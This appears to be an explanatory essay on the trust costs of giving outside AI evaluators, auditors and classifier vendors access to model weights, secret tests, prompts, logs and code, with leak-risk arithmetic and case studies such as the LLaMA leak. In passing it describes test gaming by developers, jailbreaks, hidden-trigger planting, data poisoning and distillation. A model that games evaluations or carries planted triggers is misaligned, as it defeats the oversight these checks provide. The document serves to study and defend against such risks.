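# Sharing sensitive material with outside AI safety services: what it costs in trust, and how the cost can be reduced

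## What safety checks need to see, and who sees it

AI safety checks are tests, audits and automated screens that look for danger in an AI system or in how people use it. The company that built a system can check it alone, but outsiders now do much of this work: evaluators test models before release, auditors read company records, and vendors sell software that screens what users type. Each of these is a safety service, meaning an outside body or product that checks an AI system or its use. A safety service needs access to what it checks, which is often material the owner would rather keep private. Sharing that material has a trust cost, which is the expected loss from relying on another party not to leak, misuse or falsify it, plus the expense of guarding against that loss.

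Suppose a government laboratory wants to know whether a company's unreleased model would help someone build a nuclear weapon. The laboratory's test questions are secret, because a good question about a weapon's design reveals something about the design. The company holds the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, and anyone with a copy of them can run and alter the model. If the laboratory types its questions into the company's system, the company can read them. If the company sends the weights to the laboratory, the laboratory has the model, and anyone who breaks into the laboratory could take it. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), written for Google DeepMind, describes high-stakes outside testing until then as a choice between exposing the questions and exposing the weights.

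A similar case arose in April 2024, when the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that looks after the US nuclear stockpile, began testing models from the AI company Anthropic for dangerous nuclear knowledge. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that Anthropic believed this was the first time a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its day, had been placed in a top-secret environment. The question of outside access now extends well beyond nuclear weapons. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) reports that by September 2026 key AI companies had committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations.

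### What a copy is worth

Weights are the most valuable thing a developer can lose. *Position* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) puts the cost of training the most advanced commercial models on the order of tens of millions of dollars, and a thief who copies the weights gets the trained model without paying that cost. The thief can also train the copy further until it no longer refuses harmful requests. Once a copy is out, the developer cannot get it back. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) recounts that Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers in February 2023, and the full model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. A leaked model loses commercial value as better ones replace it, but people can still use it to cause the same harm years later.

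Prompts are what users type, and outputs are what the model returns. Anyone with a copy of them can see what people asked in private, such as questions about a symptom, a draft contract or an unannounced product. A rival with a large number of outputs can also train its own model to imitate them, a technique known as distillation. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done this with OpenAI's models. Deleting the files afterwards does not erase what people learned from reading them or what a model learned from training on them.

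Logs are a running system's records of events, operations and changes of state. They often contain prompts and outputs, and in carelessly built systems they also contain passwords and access keys. A company can cancel a stolen key within minutes, but it can't regain control of stolen customer records. In August 2025, for example, attackers stole the access tokens of a chatbot that companies had connected to their Salesforce customer records, and used the tokens to copy large volumes of those records. Salesloft, the chatbot's vendor, said the attackers were looking for more keys and passwords.

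Source code shows how a developer trains and runs its models. An attacker who reads it learns where the weak points are, which the developer can repair, but a rival who reads it learns methods that the developer cannot take back. Someone who knows how the filters and hidden instructions around a model work can get past them more easily until the developer changes them.

Training data is the text, images and human ratings a model learned from. Ratings are expensive to collect, so a copy saves a competitor money, and an attacker who knows the data can plan how to insert poisoned examples into the next batch. The data may also contain personal material that privacy law forbids the developer to pass on, and disclosing it can't be undone. Bucknall and colleagues add a less respectable motive for secrecy, which is that it helps a developer defend itself against copyright claims. So a developer's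 wish to keep something secret does not settle whether an auditor should see it.

Unpublished tests are the evaluator's own secrets. A developer that has seen the questions can train its model on them, deliberately or by collecting them with other data, and a high score then no longer measures ability. A developer may be able to game a test just by knowing how it is scored. Bucknall and colleagues point to Volkswagen, whose cars carried software that recognised the conditions of the official emissions test and switched the emission controls to a weaker mode the rest of the time. An AI developer would not need to build a detector, since it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the system throughout. If an evaluator finds out that its questions have leaked, it can write new ones at some expense. But replacing leaked questions about weapons doesn't solve the problem, because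 their content is itself dangerous.

The public record does not show how often safety services cause such leaks. In a Google-supported report for the British defence think tank RUSI, Hurel and colleagues say that their examples do not necessarily come from outside evaluations, that some of the threats they list are hypothetical, and that companies disclose little about incidents. The Salesforce case, for instance, involved an ordinary sales chatbot. It resembles a safety service only in that it was an outside product with standing access to someone else's data.

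### Who is involved

The developer trains the model. A deployer is a business that builds the model into a product, and a user is the person or program that sends it prompts. Together, these three parties own most of the material above.

An evaluator measures what a model can do or tends to do. METR, for example, tests whether models can carry out substantial tasks on their own, and Apollo Research looks for models that covertly pursue goals their developers did not intend. Governments also have evaluators, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, which assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. An auditor looks at the company as well as the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic, evidence-based examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. Classifier and monitoring vendors work more continuously.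 A classifier is a program that sorts content into categories, such as harmful and harmless, and a vendor that hosts one receives every prompt its customers want sorted.

Other parties are involved without doing any checking. A cloud provider owns the machines that run the model, the classifier or the evaluator's software, and it can read the data they process unless something prevents it. A chip maker normally sees no data, but some protections depend on secrets built into its chips. This makes it a trusted party, meaning one whose failure or dishonesty could break a guarantee, whether or not it deserves trust. A regulator can require a check and may ask to see the findings. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to giving independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", without defining how much is sufficient. One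 firm may hold several of these roles. Google develops models and rents out cloud machines, so an evaluator that tests Google's model on Google's cloud has not reduced the number of companies it depends on.

| Check | Material it usually exposes | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability test through the developer's interface | Unpublished tests; the model's answers | Developer sees the tests; evaluator sees the answers |
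| Test of a model's internals | Weights or partial internals | Evaluator |
| Hosted classifier | Users' prompts and the model's outputs | Classifier vendor and its cloud provider |
| Log monitoring | Logs, including prompts and sometimes access keys | Monitoring vendor and its cloud provider |
| Hosted code scan | Source code | Scanning vendor and its cloud provider |
| Audit of training data | Training data, sometimes personal | Auditor |
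| Audit of a company | Internal documents, logs, interviews | Auditor; a regulator may see the full report |

### How far inside a check can look

With black-box access, an evaluator sees only a model's answers. With grey-box access, the evaluator can also see some of the model's internals or fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples the evaluator chooses. With white-box access, the evaluator can see everything, including the weights.

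More access allows better tests. Grey-box access typically includes the scores that a model computes for each possible next word before it picks one. An evaluator who sees only the answers has to ask the same question many times to learn how often the model gets it right, while the scores provide much of that information at once. The scores can also reveal confidential information. Bucknall and colleagues cite an attack that used such scores to work out an undisclosed dimension of a commercial model's internal design. White-box access allows even stronger methods, such as an automated search for inputs that defeat the safeguards, but it exposes the weights.

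Black-box access also carries risk, because a model can be distilled using only its answers. Hurel and colleagues rated the risks of each kind of access after workshops with AI companies, evaluators and security specialists. They rated the ability to alter a model's internals as the riskiest and found that every kind of access carries some risk. These ratings are expert judgements, not counts of incidents, and the report itself calls them indicative.

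Much of the information an auditor wants is outside the model, held in documents and logs and by the people who can explain them. Examples of this "outside-the-box" material in *Frontier AI Auditing* include training records, accounts of computing use, board minutes, approval emails and staff interviews. Questioning a model will not reveal who had the authority to stop its release, or whether the company uses a less restricted version internally.

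### Secrets on both sides

Most proposals for safer access protect the developer. Bucknall and colleagues object that the evaluator needs protection as well, and they give the problem a short formal statement. Let $P_M$ be what the model's owner wants to keep private and $R_E$ what the evaluator requires from the owner. Let $P_E$ be what the evaluator wants to keep private and $R_M$ what the owner requires from the evaluator. A mutual privacy problem exists when

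$$P_M \cap R_E \neq \emptyset \quad \text{and} \quad P_E \cap R_M \neq \emptyset,$$

that is, when each side needs something the other wants to hide.

A developer wants assurance that the evaluator stays within the agreed bounds and handles the material securely. The obvious way to get that assurance is to watch the evaluator work, but this reveals the evaluator's secret test questions, which the developer has no need to read.

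Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher at Redwood Research, sorted existing assessments by whose private information supports the published conclusions. In tests for dangerous capabilities, that information is mostly the assessor's, while in security penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break in, it is the company's.

After a year of testing, Anthropic and the NNSA set out to build a classifier that would spot conversations about nuclear weapons, as Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* reported in August 2025. The agency could not reveal classified knowledge, and the company did not want to hand over its users' conversations. So the NNSA wrote a list of warning signs at a classification level it could share, and Anthropic turned the list into a classifier. To test it, Anthropic generated more than 300 artificial prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic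 developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, and the NNSA checked whether the classifier had sorted them correctly. The classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons queries and raised no false alarms.

The classifier did raise false alarms on real traffic. During a period of news about the Middle East, it flagged people who were only discussing events, and Anthropic needed a second tool, which reviews several flagged conversations together, to clear them. The test had used artificial prompts so that neither side had to reveal its secrets, but these were tidier than what people actually type, which made the test less realistic.

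There is also a case for evaluators being less secretive. After METR, then part of a group called ARC, examined one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic said it could have helped the evaluators find more if it had known how they were working. Bucknall and colleagues accept this point but reply that a developer can help without seeing the tests by giving evaluators more access and information, even if the evaluators then spend time rediscovering what the developer already knows. Under a voluntary agreement, however, the developer can decline to give that help.

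### Three things called trust

Relying on someone means acting as though they will behave well, with or without grounds for expecting it. Trustworthiness supplies those grounds, such as a good record or a contract that makes misconduct expensive. Verification means confirming a person's claim directly, so that much less depends on that person's character.

Under zero data retention, a service promises not to store the prompts and outputs it processes. An evaluator that sends secret questions to a developer under this promise is trusting the developer to keep it. The evaluator has reason to do so if there is a contract and the developer would lose customers by breaking it. But Bucknall and colleagues could not establish whether developers extend the promise to outside evaluations, or whether anyone could check that they keep it. Some test makers have therefore held material back. For example,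 the creators of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, tested OpenAI's o3 model on a "semi-private" set and kept their fully private puzzles away from it.

Isaac and colleagues maintain that no-logging rules and contracts have long kept outsiders' test questions confidential at Google. That may well be true, but neither an evaluator nor a reader of the scores can tell. For this reason, OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* treats the uncertainty as damage to the whole field of AI evaluation, even where nobody has cheated.

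Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits, based on how much the auditor must take on the company's word. The best current practice reaches the lowest level. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels not yet feasible.

### Ways of showing less

Several arrangements reduce what each side must expose. Under structured access, outsiders use a model through a controlled interface while the developer keeps the weights. On-site evaluation keeps the material inside premises or a network that one side controls. An embedded assessor works inside a developer for weeks or months, with access to internal systems and staff. A neutral intermediary could see both sides' secrets and tell each party only what it needs to know. A secure enclave is a hardware-isolated part of a computer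 that encrypts its memory so that even the machine's operator cannot read it. In 2026 two evaluators used enclaves for a double-blind evaluation of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, in which the evaluator never sees the weights and the developer never sees the questions. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method of proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For some checks, such as screening prompts, the owner of the material can run the checking software on its own machines without sending the material to anyone.

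## What it costs to trust one more party

A developer that lets an outsider check its model takes on possible losses that it would not otherwise face, and so does an evaluator that shows a developer its questions. The trust cost $T$ counts the added losses on both sides. For one check by one outside party,

$$T = p_L L + p_M M + p_F F + S,$$

where $p_L$ is the chance of a leak and $L$ the loss if one happens, $p_M$ and $M$ are the chance and loss for misuse, $p_F$ and $F$ are the chance and loss for falsified results, and $S$ is the cost of safeguards, legal work and delay.

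A leak happens when material reaches someone the owner never agreed to share it with, through theft, carelessness or deliberate disclosure. A party that legitimately holds the material can also misuse it by using it for a purpose the owner didn't agree to, as when a developer trains its model on an evaluator's questions. The owner may never find out about such misuse, because the material doesn't reach anyone new.

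Either side can falsify a result. A developer can submit a better-behaved model than the one it sells, and an evaluator can report tests it never ran. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023) calls the underlying difficulty the edit problem, in which whoever stores information can alter it before passing it on and the recipient cannot tell. Much of $F$ falls on people outside the arrangement, such as a hospital that buys a model because it passed the evaluation.

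As for $S$, Beers and Toner (2025) report in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* that outside research on AI systems typically requires lengthy legal agreements, a secure physical facility or tight limits on the questions. The money pays for controls such as those Hurel and colleagues recommend, which include security screening of the evaluator's staff, hardware login keys, session logs, access that expires automatically, and contract clauses on destroying data and reporting breaches. $S$ also includes the cost of delay, because a developer with a finished model loses sales while lawyers negotiate, and a test that ends after the release is too late to prevent it.

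Trust cost exists only because of the test, so it is separate from the danger of the model itself. A model that can help design a weapon is dangerous whether or not anyone tests it, and a harmless model with expensive weights can have a high trust cost. The two overlap when a dangerous model's weights leak, because the harm that follows counts towards $L$, but only the harm that the leak adds. If the developer was going to publish the weights next month anyway, a leak today adds little to $L$.

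### The arithmetic of one more holder

No public data give leak rates for safety services, so the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose that $n$ parties each hold a copy of the same secret, and that each leaks it with probability $p$, independently of the others. Each keeps the secret with probability $1-p$, all of them keep it with probability $(1-p)^n$, and so

$$P(\text{at least one leak}) = 1-(1-p)^n.$$

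If five holders each independently have a 2% chance of leaking the material, the chance of at least one leak is $1-0.98^5$, or 9.6%. A sixth holder raises this to 11.4%. The owner can reduce it to 4.9% by choosing five more careful holders with a 1% chance each, or to 4.0% by using only two holders at 2%. If the 2% is a yearly rate and the five holders keep their copies for three years, the chance of a leak grows to 26%, which is a good reason to make evaluators delete the material when they finish.

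Whether a check is worth its trust cost depends on what it might find. Let $q$ be the chance that the model has a serious hidden defect, $d$ the added chance that this check catches it, and $H$ the harm averted if it does. Leaving aside misuse, falsification and the cost of safeguards, and writing $p$ for the chance of a leak, the check pays when

$$q\,d\,H > p\,L.$$

With $q = 5\%$, $d = 0.3$ and $p = 2\%$, the left side is $0.015H$ and the right side is $0.02L$, so $H$ must exceed about $1.33L$. If a leak would cost \$100 million, the defect would have to do at least \$133 million of harm. Safeguards raise this threshold unless they also lower $p$. For example, spending 1% of $L$ on safeguards that have no effect on leaks would raise it to $2L$.

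Deeper access usually raises both $d$ and $p$, so its value depends on how the two increases compare. Suppose that seeing the model's internals raises $d$ from 0.3 to 0.5 and $p$ from 2% to 3%. The extra benefit is $0.01H$ and the extra cost is $0.01L$, so the deeper check is worth having if $H$ exceeds $L$. This is always true if the shallow check was worth having, because that already required $H$ to exceed $1.33L$. If the deeper access instead raised $p$ to 5%, $H$ would have to exceed $3L$, and the shallow check would be better if $H$ were between $1.33L$ and $3L$.

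The test also assumes that somebody acts on what the evaluator finds. If the developer fixes only half the defects, the benefit halves and the threshold doubles to about $2.67L$. A falsified pass can make $d$ negative, because customers who would have been careful with an untested model may stop being careful.

### Shared suppliers and unshared losses

In practice, holders are rarely independent. Several evaluators may rent machines from the same cloud provider or use the same software to store their files. For one owner with one secret, this can make a leak less likely than the formula predicts. If the five holders could only fail together, the chance of at least one leak would be 2% instead of 9.6%. More often, the shared supplier adds its own risk. A 1% chance of a breach at the supplier, on top of the holders' separate risks, brings the total to 10.5%.

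Sharing an evaluator makes an industry-wide leak much more likely. Suppose five developers each hire a different evaluator, and each evaluator has an independent 2% chance of leaking. The chance that all five developers lose their secrets is about three in a billion. If they all hire the same evaluator, and one breach exposes everything it holds, that chance is 2%. The expected number of leaks is the same in both cases, but with a shared evaluator they happen all at once. This happened in the theft through Salesloft's chatbot, where one vendor's stolen tokens opened the records of many customers.

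The other weak assumption is that one party weighs all the costs and benefits. In practice the developer decides how much access to give, and it bears most of $L$, while the public bears most of $H$. If the developer would suffer only a tenth of the harm from a defect, it will agree to a check only when $0.1\,q\,d\,H > p\,L$. With the same numbers, it will refuse any check for which $H$ is below about $13.3L$, even though a check is worth having whenever $H$ is above $1.33L$. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, likewise argue that market incentives conflict with society's interests when developers regulate themselves.

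But a leak can also harm people who never dealt with the developer, through what thieves do with its weights. If their losses equal the developer's own loss, $L$, society's threshold rises to about $2.67L$, and the range of checks the developer wrongly refuses shrinks. If a model is dangerous enough, the public's loss from a leak could be many times the developer's. The same incentives would then lead the developer to hand out copies too freely, or to protect them too little.

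### Which kinds of access experts fear most

Hurel and colleagues' May 2026 study for RUSI is a detailed attempt to rate the security side of these risks. They held three online workshops between October and December 2025 and drew on 39 experts. They sort the dangers of outside access into seven categories:

- model theft, by copying the weights or by distillation;
- capability reconstruction, in which someone learns enough about the training process to build a similar model;
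- model manipulation, such as planting a hidden trigger or removing a safety control;
- jailbreaks, which get past the safeguards without changing the model;
- accidental exposure;
- credential compromise, in which an attacker obtains an evaluator's logins;
- access persistence, in which an evaluator's access outlives the evaluation and an attacker exploits it.

They treat weaponisation, the use of the model to do real harm, as a possible result of the others. Their access-risk matrix then rates each kind of access against each danger. A high rating means that the access is a primary mechanism of the attack, which would be significantly harder without it. These are the combinations with that rating:

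| Kind of access | Dangers rated high |
|---|---|
| Changing the model's internals | Manipulation, jailbreaks, weaponisation, access persistence |
| Reading the model's internals | Theft, accidental exposure |
| Training data | Capability reconstruction, accidental exposure |
| The machines that run the model | Credential compromise, access persistence |
| Sending queries | Jailbreaks |
| Evaluation data and results | Accidental exposure |
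| Connected tools and software | Access persistence |

The ratings describe how much a kind of access helps an attacker. They do not give the chance of an attack or the loss if one happens, so the matrix does not supply $p$ or $L$. Hurel and colleagues place queries among the least risky kinds of access overall, but queries still receive a high rating for jailbreaks because people jailbreak a model by sending it queries. If the public can already query the same model, an evaluator's queries add very little to the danger of jailbreaks.

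The matrix also leaves out some risks of trusting another party. It concerns what a developer may lose, so it does not cover the risk to an evaluator that its secret questions will reach the developer. It also has no category for falsified results.

Some threats on the list remain hypothetical, and the evidence for access persistence is especially thin. Hurel and colleagues' example is a contractor working on Anthropic's models that left a folder of instructions open to anyone. They call this a misconfiguration, and the press report they cite found no sign of malicious use. Google's support for the study also deserves some weight, since a developer that wants to limit access could cite a long list of dangers as a reason. But the recommendations don't favor limiting access, and the first on the study's summary page is that security concerns should not impede safety-critical evaluation.

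### The LLaMA leak

The 2023 leak of Meta's LLaMA is the best-known case of shared weights getting out. Meta had said it would approve researchers case by case, CyberScoop reported. On 3 March, about a week after Meta began taking requests, someone posted a link to the full model on the forum 4chan. Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* described it as the first time a major technology company's confidential AI model had leaked to the public.

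In June, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the leaders of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to ask how many researchers Meta had approved and how it had vetted them. The number matters because each recipient adds to the risk of a leak. If Meta had approved 100 people and each had a 1% chance of passing the model on, the chance of a leak would have been 63%. Even at 0.1% each, it would have been 9.5%. Careful vetting can lower $p$, the chance that any one recipient leaks the model, but with enough recipients a leak is still likely.

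Hurel and colleagues describe the recipients as working on safety and security safeguards, but the senators' letter describes a more general research release, which Meta hoped would advance work on problems such as bias, toxicity and misinformation. The case is therefore poor evidence of how a professional evaluator under contract would treat a model, but better evidence of what can happen when a developer gives out copies at all. The senators asked whether Meta had considered letting researchers use the model through an interface or in a restricted environment that Meta provided, either of which could have kept the weights with Meta.

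Meta may not have thought it had much to lose. According to the letter, its chief AI scientist had said that open models were key to its commercial success. The senators were worried about harm to other people from spam, fraud and malware. They pointed out that LLaMA would write a message posing as someone's son and asking for money, which ChatGPT refused to do. The consequences they could cite by June were milder, such as automated conversations on the dating app Tinder. They also accepted that researchers can do things with a full model that they can't easily do with a closed one.

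The leak became known within days because the leaker posted the model publicly. A thief who kept the copy private would have left no such sign.

### Keeping people away from the weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) describes five levels of security that a developer would need to stop attackers ranging from amateurs to the most capable states. It draws on interviews with 32 experts, including security staff at AI companies and national security officials. Level two already requires the developer to gather all copies of the weights on a limited number of monitored systems with controlled access. Level three, meant to stop criminal syndicates and dishonest insiders, requires the developer to reduce the number of people with authorised access and to let them reach the weights only through software that makes copying difficult.

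Some of the experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of authorised people falls to something like the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. RAND says better interfaces make this dispute less pressing. A person who can run the model but cannot copy its weights no longer counts as a holder of the weights in the arithmetic above, though that person may still be able to distil the model.

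RAND warns that an additional, less secure copy of the weights can undo otherwise comprehensive security, and a copy on an evaluator's machines could easily be less secure. It also mentions outside auditors, along with employees, as people whose stolen logins could give an attacker a starting point inside the developer's network, so an auditor with a login to that network can add to the risk without holding the weights.

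RAND's June 2024 revision of the report only added acknowledgements, corrected the formatting and expanded an appendix. The substantial later work, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which RAND published in July 2026, extends the advice on weights to the know-how behind a model and leaves the earlier advice in place. Such know-how is valuable. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models about every eight months.

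Know-how is also much harder to contain than weights, which fill terabytes of storage. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways of stealing it, and point out that some of it can leak through a short conversation or a glance at a screen. Their main remedy is compartmentalisation, where each person learns only the part they need. This conflicts with a thorough audit, in which outsiders read training records and question staff to see how the parts fit together. Even an evaluator who never touches the weights can leave knowing a valuable training method, which encryption cannot prevent.

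The strictest levels place a heavy burden on developers. To protect know-how against capable states, a developer might need isolated facilities, intensive vetting of staff, and limits on travel and remote work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave it to each developer to decide which secrets justify these measures. The researchers' estimates, like RAND's earlier ones, rest largely on experts' ratings of what an attacker could do.

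### Structured transparency

Giving fewer people access lowers the chance of a leak, but it also leaves fewer people who can find a defect. Trask and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, look for a way round this trade-off by controlling what each party can learn and do with the information. They start from the copy problem, which is that a sender can no longer control how a recipient uses information once the recipient has a copy. They consider this problem unsolvable, but senders can avoid handing over copies that the recipient doesn't need.

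Two related problems make the copy problem worse. The bundling problem is that the fact someone needs comes attached to other facts. A driving licence shows a doorman that its holder is old enough to enter, but also shows the holder's height and eye colour. Similarly, an evaluator who needs to know whether a model will explain a dangerous procedure may have to receive the whole model to find out. The recursive oversight problem is that anyone appointed to watch over the information, such as an auditor hired to make sure an evaluator behaves, becomes another party that knows even more and must also be watched.

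Trask and colleagues propose five guarantees that an information-sharing arrangement can offer. Few uses need all five, and an arrangement may give a guarantee to only one side.

**Input privacy** means that a party can process information without seeing it, as a postman does when he carries a sealed letter. When an evaluator tests a secret model with secret questions, input privacy lets the evaluator get the model's answers without seeing the weights, and lets the developer run the model without seeing the questions.

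**Output privacy** means that the recipient of a result cannot work backwards from it to the private information. This is a separate guarantee, because a perfectly sealed test can still produce a revealing report. One technical tool for it is differential privacy, which adds random noise to a result. If $D$ and $D'$ are two sets of records that differ in one record, then a method $A$ satisfies it when, for every set of possible results $R$,

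$$\Pr[A(D)\in R] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D')\in R].$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, for example, including any one person's record can make a given result at most about 10.5% more likely, so a reader of the result learns very little about that record. This protection makes the result less exact.

**Input verification** lets the recipient check that the information going into the process is genuine, as a signature does for a letter. In a safety test, the evaluator would want proof that the model being tested is the one customers will use. Cryptography can often provide such proof without revealing the rest of the information. For instance, a digital licence could prove the holder's age without showing the other details on it.

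**Output verification** means that someone can check that the processing was correct, for example, that a score came from the agreed questions and marking. An ordinary auditor does this by inspecting the records, which brings back the recursive oversight problem. Trask and colleagues argue that technical tools can let an auditor confirm that the right tests ran while learning only their results.

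**Flow governance** means that the parties with a stake in the information can hold each other to the agreed uses. For example, two developers might each hold half of a key so that neither can start a new computation alone. The guarantee is about power as much as secrecy, since it covers who may approve a test, stop one or change the rules later.

The two kinds of privacy reduce the chance of leaks, the two kinds of verification reduce the chance of falsified results, and flow governance is the main protection against misuse. Tlaie and Farrell use the same five headings to organise technical safeguards for remote tests of AI models. Trask and colleagues say the tools can solve the problem of recursive oversight, which may be too optimistic. An auditor who sees only results is less dangerous than one who sees everything, but somebody still has to make the tools and check that they work. The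 guarantees also don't show whether a use of information is good, as Trask and colleagues make clear, so a badly chosen test can satisfy all five.

A 2023 pilot with the French video platform Dailymotion shows that some of the guarantees can hold without the others. As Beers and Toner describe it, outside researchers wanted to know whether Dailymotion's algorithm favoured sexually suggestive videos. Dailymotion put its records on a secure server and gave the researchers made-up data to use while writing their code. It then read and approved the code and let it run on the real records. The researchers learned that the algorithm did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos. Because they never saw the records, the two sides could skip an extensive legal review.

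So Dailymotion had input privacy at a low cost in $S$. The researchers had less protection, because Dailymotion could refuse any question and could read their code, which would be unacceptable for a secret test. Beers and Toner say that future versions could include ways to stop an owner from deleting records before an audit or swapping in a different model. They also propose legislation that would require owners to cooperate with important research they would rather refuse.

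## Prompts, logs and code sent to classifiers and monitors

Dailymotion kept its records on its own server and approved the code that read them. A business that screens its customers' messages with a hosted classifier has far less control, because it sends the text to the vendor, perhaps thousands of times a day, and nobody at the business checks what is sent. How much the business has to trust the vendor depends largely on details such as how long the vendor keeps logs and which of its staff can open them.

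### One message, step by step

Suppose a woman types her name and the drug she takes into an online pharmacy's chatbot and asks whether she can double the dose. The pharmacy's application receives the message, probably saves it, and sends a copy to a vendor's classifier through an API, an interface that lets one program call another. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* describes the data flow for Google's hosted screening service. The classifier inspects the prompt, the application forwards it to the language model, and the classifier inspects the reply before the user sees it. The vendor therefore receives both the woman's question and the answer.

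The classifier usually returns a category, such as dangerous content, and a level of confidence. The customer sets the confidence level required to flag a message, and a lower threshold catches more harmful messages but also flags more innocent ones. The classifier's output is only a recommendation, so the application has to do any blocking itself.

Model Armor processes text in memory and discards it after each check unless the customer turns on logging. The overview says the log entries may contain "metadata or snippets", but Google Cloud's *Configure logging* says they include the prompt and the response. Google also advises new customers to start in a mode that flags messages without blocking them, so that they can adjust the filters. This mode is useless without logging, so a pharmacy that follows the advice will store its customers' medical questions from the start.

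A reviewer may then read the flagged messages to check whether the classifier was right. If harmful messages are rare, most of the flagged ones will be harmless. Suppose 1,000 messages in a million are harmful, and the classifier catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It flags 900 harmful messages and 9,990 harmless ones, so about 92% of the private messages the reviewer reads are harmless. Reducing false alarms therefore protects people's privacy and saves the reviewer time.

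The vendor's subcontractors may handle the text too. For example, OpenAI uses the network company Cloudflare to decrypt requests sent to its American and European addresses. Each subcontractor could also leak the message, and the woman at the pharmacy has no contract with any of them.

### What four vendors promise

OpenAI's moderation endpoint is a free classifier for text and images. OpenAI keeps no abuse-monitoring logs of what customers send to the endpoint and doesn't train on the content. Microsoft sells a similar classifier, Azure AI Content Safety, and Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells Bedrock Guardrails, a set of filters for applications built on its Bedrock model service.

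| Service | What the vendor keeps | Review by the vendor's staff | Use for training | Location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | No content | No stored content to review | No | Regional options for parts of OpenAI's API |
| Google Model Armor | No content, unless the customer turns on logging | No stored content to review by default | Only with permission, under Google Cloud's general terms | Chosen jurisdiction, with fewer filters in some |
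| Azure AI Content Safety | No user data after processing | Samples the customer volunteers | Volunteered samples can help improve the service | Microsoft's cloud or the customer's premises |
| Bedrock Guardrails | No content under Bedrock's general rule, with exceptions for abuse | Possible in limited circumstances | No | Chosen region, or others in the same geography if the customer allows it |

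The source wording is less clear-cut than the table. Microsoft says in *Azure AI Content Safety* that it does not store user data "after the translation process", a phrase that seems to belong to a different product. It adds in *Data, privacy, and security for Azure AI Content Safety* that staff may manually review real examples if a customer chooses to supply them. For Bedrock as a whole, AWS says without qualification in *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* that it does not store inputs or outputs. But in *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, it reserves the right to store or review them in certain limited circumstances. A customer who read only the first AWS page would expect more protection than AWS has promised.

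The filters available to a customer can depend on where its text is processed. Google Cloud offers all of Model Armor's features in its United States and European Union locations, but fewer in places such as Britain, Japan and Canada if the customer wants processing to stay within the country. A British customer can switch that restriction off to get the missing filters, but its text may then leave Britain. AWS has an optional feature that spreads screening over several data centres. A prompt may then leave the customer's chosen region, but it stays within the same wider geography, such as the United States.

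A classifier vendor's promise not to keep data does little good if the same message also goes to a hosted language model whose provider may keep it. OpenAI's moderation endpoint retains nothing, but most of its other endpoints generate abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and responses and which OpenAI normally keeps for up to 30 days. Similarly, the content filter in Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service retains nothing, but a separate abuse-monitoring system may save flagged samples for people to review. Large customers can apply to Microsoft to change that monitoring.

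The amount of text a thief could take at any moment depends on how fast messages arrive and how long the vendor keeps them. If $\lambda$ is the number of messages arriving per day and $T$ the number of days the vendor keeps each one, the stock is

$$N = \lambda T.$$

If a pharmacy sends a million messages a month to a vendor that keeps them for 30 days, the vendor holds about a million messages at any time. If the vendor instead deletes each message after one second of processing, it holds less than one on average. An attacker inside the vendor's systems could still copy messages as they pass through, but would need to stay there for a month to collect as many as they could copy at once from a 30-day log.

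### Transcripts and repositories

Services that monitor AI agents need to see the many steps an agent takes to carry out a task, such as opening files, running commands and visiting websites. Watcher, from Apollo Research, checks agents' logs for behaviour the user would not want. Docent, from the non-profit laboratory Transluce, uses language models to search and summarise large collections of agent transcripts.

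Agent transcripts reveal much more than a chat message. If an agent takes 200 steps and each leaves 500 words of commands and results, the transcript runs to 100,000 words, the length of a novel. If the agent opened a configuration file, the transcript may contain a working password. Removing such material can make monitoring ineffective, because a monitor needs the name of the file to assess whether the agent should have opened it.

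Agents can also send material to other companies through outside tools. OpenAI warns that the tool owner's retention policy then applies to that material, even if the customer has zero data retention with OpenAI. OpenAI doesn't offer zero data retention for its hosted tool for running evaluations, and it stores material there until someone deletes it.

Code scanners look for security flaws and leaked passwords, and some now use language models. A hosted scanner usually needs standing permission to read a customer's repository, which holds the full source code and its past versions. Scanners that propose fixes often have permission to change the code as well, so an attacker who takes over such a scanner could alter its customers' software.

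In January 2025, researchers at Kudelski Security found a flaw in CodeRabbit, an AI service that reviews code for defects, that let them run their own commands on its production servers. They obtained a key that could have given them read and write access to about a million repositories, some of them private. CodeRabbit fixed the flaw within hours of the researchers reporting it and said it had found no sign of misuse. The case is evidence of how much one scanner can expose, but not that anyone stole code.

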